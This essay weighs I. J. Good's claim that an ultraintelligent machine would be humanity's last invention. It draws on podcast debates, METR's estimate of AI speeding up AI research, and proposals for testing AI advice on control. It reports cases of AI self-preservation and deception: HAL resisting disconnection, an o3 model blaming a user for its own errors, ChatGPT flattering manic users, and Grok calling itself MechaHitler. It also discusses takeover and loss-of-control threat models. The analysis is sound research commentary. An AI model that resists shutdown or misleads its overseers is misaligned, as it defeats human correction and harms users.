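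Good did work on the film, as a consultant to Kubrick on computers. Kubrick also consulted Minsky. In the novel that Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the film, "Minsky and Good" found a way in the 1980s to grow neural networks automatically, which led to HAL's artificial brain. This resembles Good's own bet on neural networks in 1965. Clarke also wrote that HAL could pass the Turing test "with ease", and that Turing had settled whether such a machine could think.

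Kubrick and Clarke wrote the story, including HAL's killings, and the usual accounts of Good's consultancy mention computers but do not describe any contribution to the plot. In Clarke's novel, HAL is more complicated than a machine that calmly removes people who are in its way. It breaks down because mission control has told it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, which conflicts with its design as a truthful machine. When the astronauts talk of disconnecting it, it tries to protect itself.

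Good did not describe a machine like HAL in his IBM lecture or 1965 paper. The closest passage is in his 1970 remarks on the power switch, which lukeprog quotes, where the machine has its opponents "imprisoned or executed" if necessary. Good published these remarks two years after the film, so HAL may have influenced him.

Clarke and Kubrick could also have found the idea in earlier fiction. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm do so by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. Good may have suggested something similar to Kubrick in conversation, but the podcast's claim needs better evidence than his name among the consultants.

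### Whether science fiction helps

After HAL, Mills turns to a dispute about science fiction. Justin Murphy, a social scientist and online commentator, argues in the episode that fears about AI rest mainly on science fiction. Sam Harris thinks it makes the danger too entertaining for people to take seriously. Hanson says stories motivate both the people who want to build intelligent machines and those who fear them.

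Some history supports Murphy, since both Turing and Shannon referred to *Erewhon*. But Wiener argued partly from the behaviour of an actual draughts program, and Good's reasoning about machines that design machines does not depend on a story. A danger can be real even if a novelist thought of it first, so Murphy would have to show what is wrong with the arguments themselves.

Good faced a version of this problem in 1965. He noted that his point seldom came up outside science fiction and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", but he did not explain how to tell when.

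Harris's complaint fits what happened to Turing's prediction. In 2004 Copeland called it comic-strip stuff and described the vision as "hackneyed". It was less familiar in 1951, and became hackneyed largely because novels and films repeated it for the next half century. The complaint is harder to apply to HAL, because a frightening film may also have led some viewers who would never have read Wiener in *Science* to worry about AI.

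Minsky's career mixed AI research with science fiction. He helped found the field in 1956 and advised Kubrick on HAL in the 1960s. In 1992 he and Harry Harrison published a science fiction novel, *The Turing Option*, whose preface features Turing's test.

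## What each camp makes of the claim, and the evidence

Most guests in the last three numbered episodes agree with Good that a superintelligent machine could take over the work of inventing. They disagree about his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Longview later gave an episode to the sceptics, who doubt either that the machine is coming or that it would change things quickly.

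### The accelerationists

*The Accelerationists* (2025), an episode of The Last Invention, begins at a United Nations conference in Geneva, where a roboticist shows Mills and Warner an insect-like drone meant to inspect individual tomato plants. The geneticist David Sinclair describes a pill that would reset a person's age. This camp values the machine for the problems it would solve once built. One speaker in a clip calls AI "the most important invention that humanity will ever make", which is different from calling it the last.

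Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, makes the best argument in the episode, though he dislikes being called an accelerationist. He says people should think of threats to humanity's existence as a portfolio that includes nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change. Superintelligence would add a new risk but could reduce the others, and he expects the total risk to fall. Good opened his paper with a similar claim, that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he left out the reason that Hoffman gives.

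Whether the total risk falls depends on the numbers, which Hoffman doesn't give. Suppose people would face a 10% chance of extinction this century without a superintelligence, and having one would cut the risk from other causes to 4%. Building it would improve their chances of survival only if its own risk of causing extinction were below about 6%. Even if it removed every other danger, its own risk would have to be below 10%.

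The other main guest, Guillaume Verdon, runs an AI hardware company and co-founded a movement called effective accelerationism. He largely gives up on Good's condition. He expects people to have a few ways of influencing AI, much as interest rates influence an economy, but says, "I just don't think we'll have control forever over these systems." He trusts markets more than safety research to keep AI useful to people.

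On Good's wording, a machine that people can't control would not be the last invention they need, because they would still need something to protect them from it. Verdon doesn't expect people to stop inventing. He describes a future with new factories and more jobs, where individuals use AI to carry out almost any idea they have.

### The doomers

The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025) is the only one of the three episodes to mention Good. In a clip from the 2000s, Yudkowsky credits Good with the term "intelligence explosion" and calls intelligence "the trick that does all other tricks at the same time". The episode presents him in the clip as an enthusiast. Yudkowsky still thinks an ultraintelligent machine would be enormously capable but no longer thinks its makers could control it.

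Mills interviews Connor Leahy and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares says that AI is "grown, not crafted". Developers collect a large amount of data, and computers adjust billions of numbers until the system produces good answers. The developers can run the system but can't tell from the numbers how it will behave. One guest says that people understand basically nothing of what goes on inside. That is too strong, since researchers can identify some of the concepts a model represents, but they are a long way from predicting its behaviour.

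The guests' example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company thought Grok's answers were too "woke" and adjusted it. Soon afterwards, with some encouragement from users, Grok called itself MechaHitler. This shows that xAI controlled one chatbot clumsily, but it doesn't prove that better control is impossible.

Soares's more general argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want things that merely went along with having descendants, and once they had technology they invented junk food and birth control. A machine that developers train to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that only went along with helpfulness during training. Unlike evolution, developers can test a system and retrain it, but that would help much less if the first serious failure came from a machine too powerful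 to correct.

An example in the episode bears on Good's condition. If someone asks ChatGPT what to say to a user who shows signs of mania, it recommends telling the user to get some sleep. But in some long conversations with such users, it has told them they are the chosen one. So a system can give good advice about how it should behave and not follow it. A machine could literally meet Good's condition, by telling people how to control it, and still be dangerous.

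Soares and Leahy want governments to ban the development of superintelligence by treaty. They say nobody now knows how to build it safely, but they don't claim that doing so is impossible. Hoffman thinks a general agreement to slow down is unrealistic, because people have never managed one on anything so important, and he says that appeals to stop will slow only the developers who care about safety. The doomers answer that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons.

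The episode also mentions Musk's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. If he is right, Hoffman's portfolio argument fails unless AI would remove dangers at least as large.

### The scouts

In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says it would be "very bad" if people never developed superintelligence, because superintelligence could prevent many early deaths and relieve poverty. (He says about 100 million people die each year, but the actual number is about 60 million.) He also hopes it would give people better advice and that AI diplomats could negotiate agreements human diplomats don't have time for. This is the closest any camp comes to Good's picture of a machine that helps people by telling them things.

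The scouts want people to work out how to control the machine before it arrives. In The Last Invention's *Ready or Not* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton explains how countries could cooperate on this. He expects governments to share research on making AI not want to take over, because no government wants that to happen, even while they keep secret their methods for making it more intelligent. This depends on his belief that the two kinds of research use different techniques, but they have overlapped before. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them both more obedient and much better products.

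The scouts' history shows how hard cooperation is. In 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in Puerto Rico. Many of them later signed a set of principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Tegmark tells Mills he finds it depressing how some of the principles have aged.

Liv Boeree, a poker champion who studies game theory, blames a trap she calls Moloch, after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. Each company would like more time to test its models, but it releases them early because it expects its competitors to do the same. She wants the United States and China to try diplomacy first, and she cites the reduction in nuclear weapons from a peak of more than 60,000.

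MacAskill also raises a problem that Good's condition misses. Good wrote that the machine must be docile enough to tell "us" how to control it, but a machine that fully obeys one person could be a disaster for everyone else. A president with an army of obedient robots could stay in power illegally, because no soldier would refuse an order. The heads of AI companies might be able to do something similar.

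### The sceptics

Longview's "The AI Skeptics" runs about 76 minutes, longer than any of the eight numbered episodes. In it, Mills interviews the writer and podcaster Ed Zitron, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

Zitron represents the view that AI is a con by the technology industry. In Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he argued that AI brings no real return on investment and that subscription prices hide what it costs to run. If he is right, the companies may run out of money before they build AGI. That would be a reason to expect delay, but it wouldn't refute Good's argument about what an ultraintelligent machine would do. Good himself thought a machine of only human ability would be uneconomical.

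Marcus represents the view that today's language models can't reach AGI without new ideas. Good could have accepted this, since he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of thought. Marcus's view would matter most if people took decades to find the missing ideas, but the delay could be short if AI systems helped to find them.

Narayanan, by contrast, accepts that AI is powerful. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that its effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. On this view, even if a machine were very inventive, its inventions would take effect only as people and institutions put them to use.

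### Whether AI's improvement of AI compounds

Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to help bring about the next. The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

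The estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

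METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be about 1.2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

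One such factor could be a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A technique like this can speed up progress for a while even if people invented it without help from AI.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

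Even if METR's figures are right, they show that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that the gains are compounding. If AI doubled the speed of research and its contribution then stopped growing, every year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is fast but steady. For an explosion, the speed has to keep rising, say from two times the old rate to four and then eight. In the earlier example of machines designing their successors, METR has measured something like the first gain, and the argument depends on how large the later ones are.

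METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without needing people, less than a year away. He also listed ways this could be wrong, including bottlenecks nobody has noticed yet.

Computing power could become a bottleneck. An AI researcher might think of a better algorithm much faster than a company could build a data centre, but researchers also have to test their ideas, and a million of them would not help much if they were all waiting for the same computers.

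METR could do much to settle the question by repeating its assessment in a year. If it found progress at around four times the old rate, with AI responsible for most of the increase, that would be strong evidence of compounding. If progress were still near twice the old rate, AI's help would look more like a one-off gain. METR would also need to test less well-specified work, where success is harder to score.

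### Whether machines can tell people how to control them

Good expected the machine itself to help people control it, which would work only if they could tell sound advice from bad. They could do this for faults that are easy to measure. If an AI system suggested a way to make a chatbot flatter people less, researchers could try it and see whether the flattery decreased. But people deciding how to control a superintelligence would often have to choose between proposals before anyone could test them properly.

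The machine might also defend bad advice. A guest in The Last Invention's episode on the doomers says he found OpenAI's o3 model very helpful for writing code, but when it got something wrong, it sometimes tried hard to persuade him that the mistake was his. This is one anecdote, and it does not show that the model meant to deceive him. A programmer can check who is right by running the code, but testing a superintelligence's advice on how to control it would be much riskier.

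Researchers could test how far people can rely on such advice by secretly planting a flaw in a system, so that they know the correct answer, and asking a similar, capable model how to control it. Judges who did not know about the flaw would try to tell good advice from bad. Good's idea would look more practical if they regularly succeeded, while the doomers' case would be stronger if models could persuade them to accept bad advice. Neither result would be conclusive about a machine far more intelligent than its judges, since the researchers would have to use a weaker one.

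### Whether people would stop inventing

Even if machines did all the inventing, people would still have to put the inventions to use, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to be slow. Their argument is strongest in fields such as medicine. Hoffman told The Last Invention that he had co-founded a company to use AI to look for cancer drugs. Any drug it finds will still need trials and regulatory approval, however quickly AI found it.

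The argument is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can start using its own new model the same day. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's researchers already benefit greatly from theirs. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore delay the benefits of an intelligence explosion without preventing the explosion.

Good wrote that people would not *need* to make another invention, but they may go on inventing because they enjoy it, want to understand what the machines have found, or don't trust the machines. They might also stop inventing while they were still needed, if companies found AI cheaper and no longer trained human inventors.

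Researchers could test whether people are still needed by comparing machines working alone with machines working alongside human experts. As long as the experts improve the results, the last necessary invention has not been made, because Good's machine would have to work as well without them in every field.
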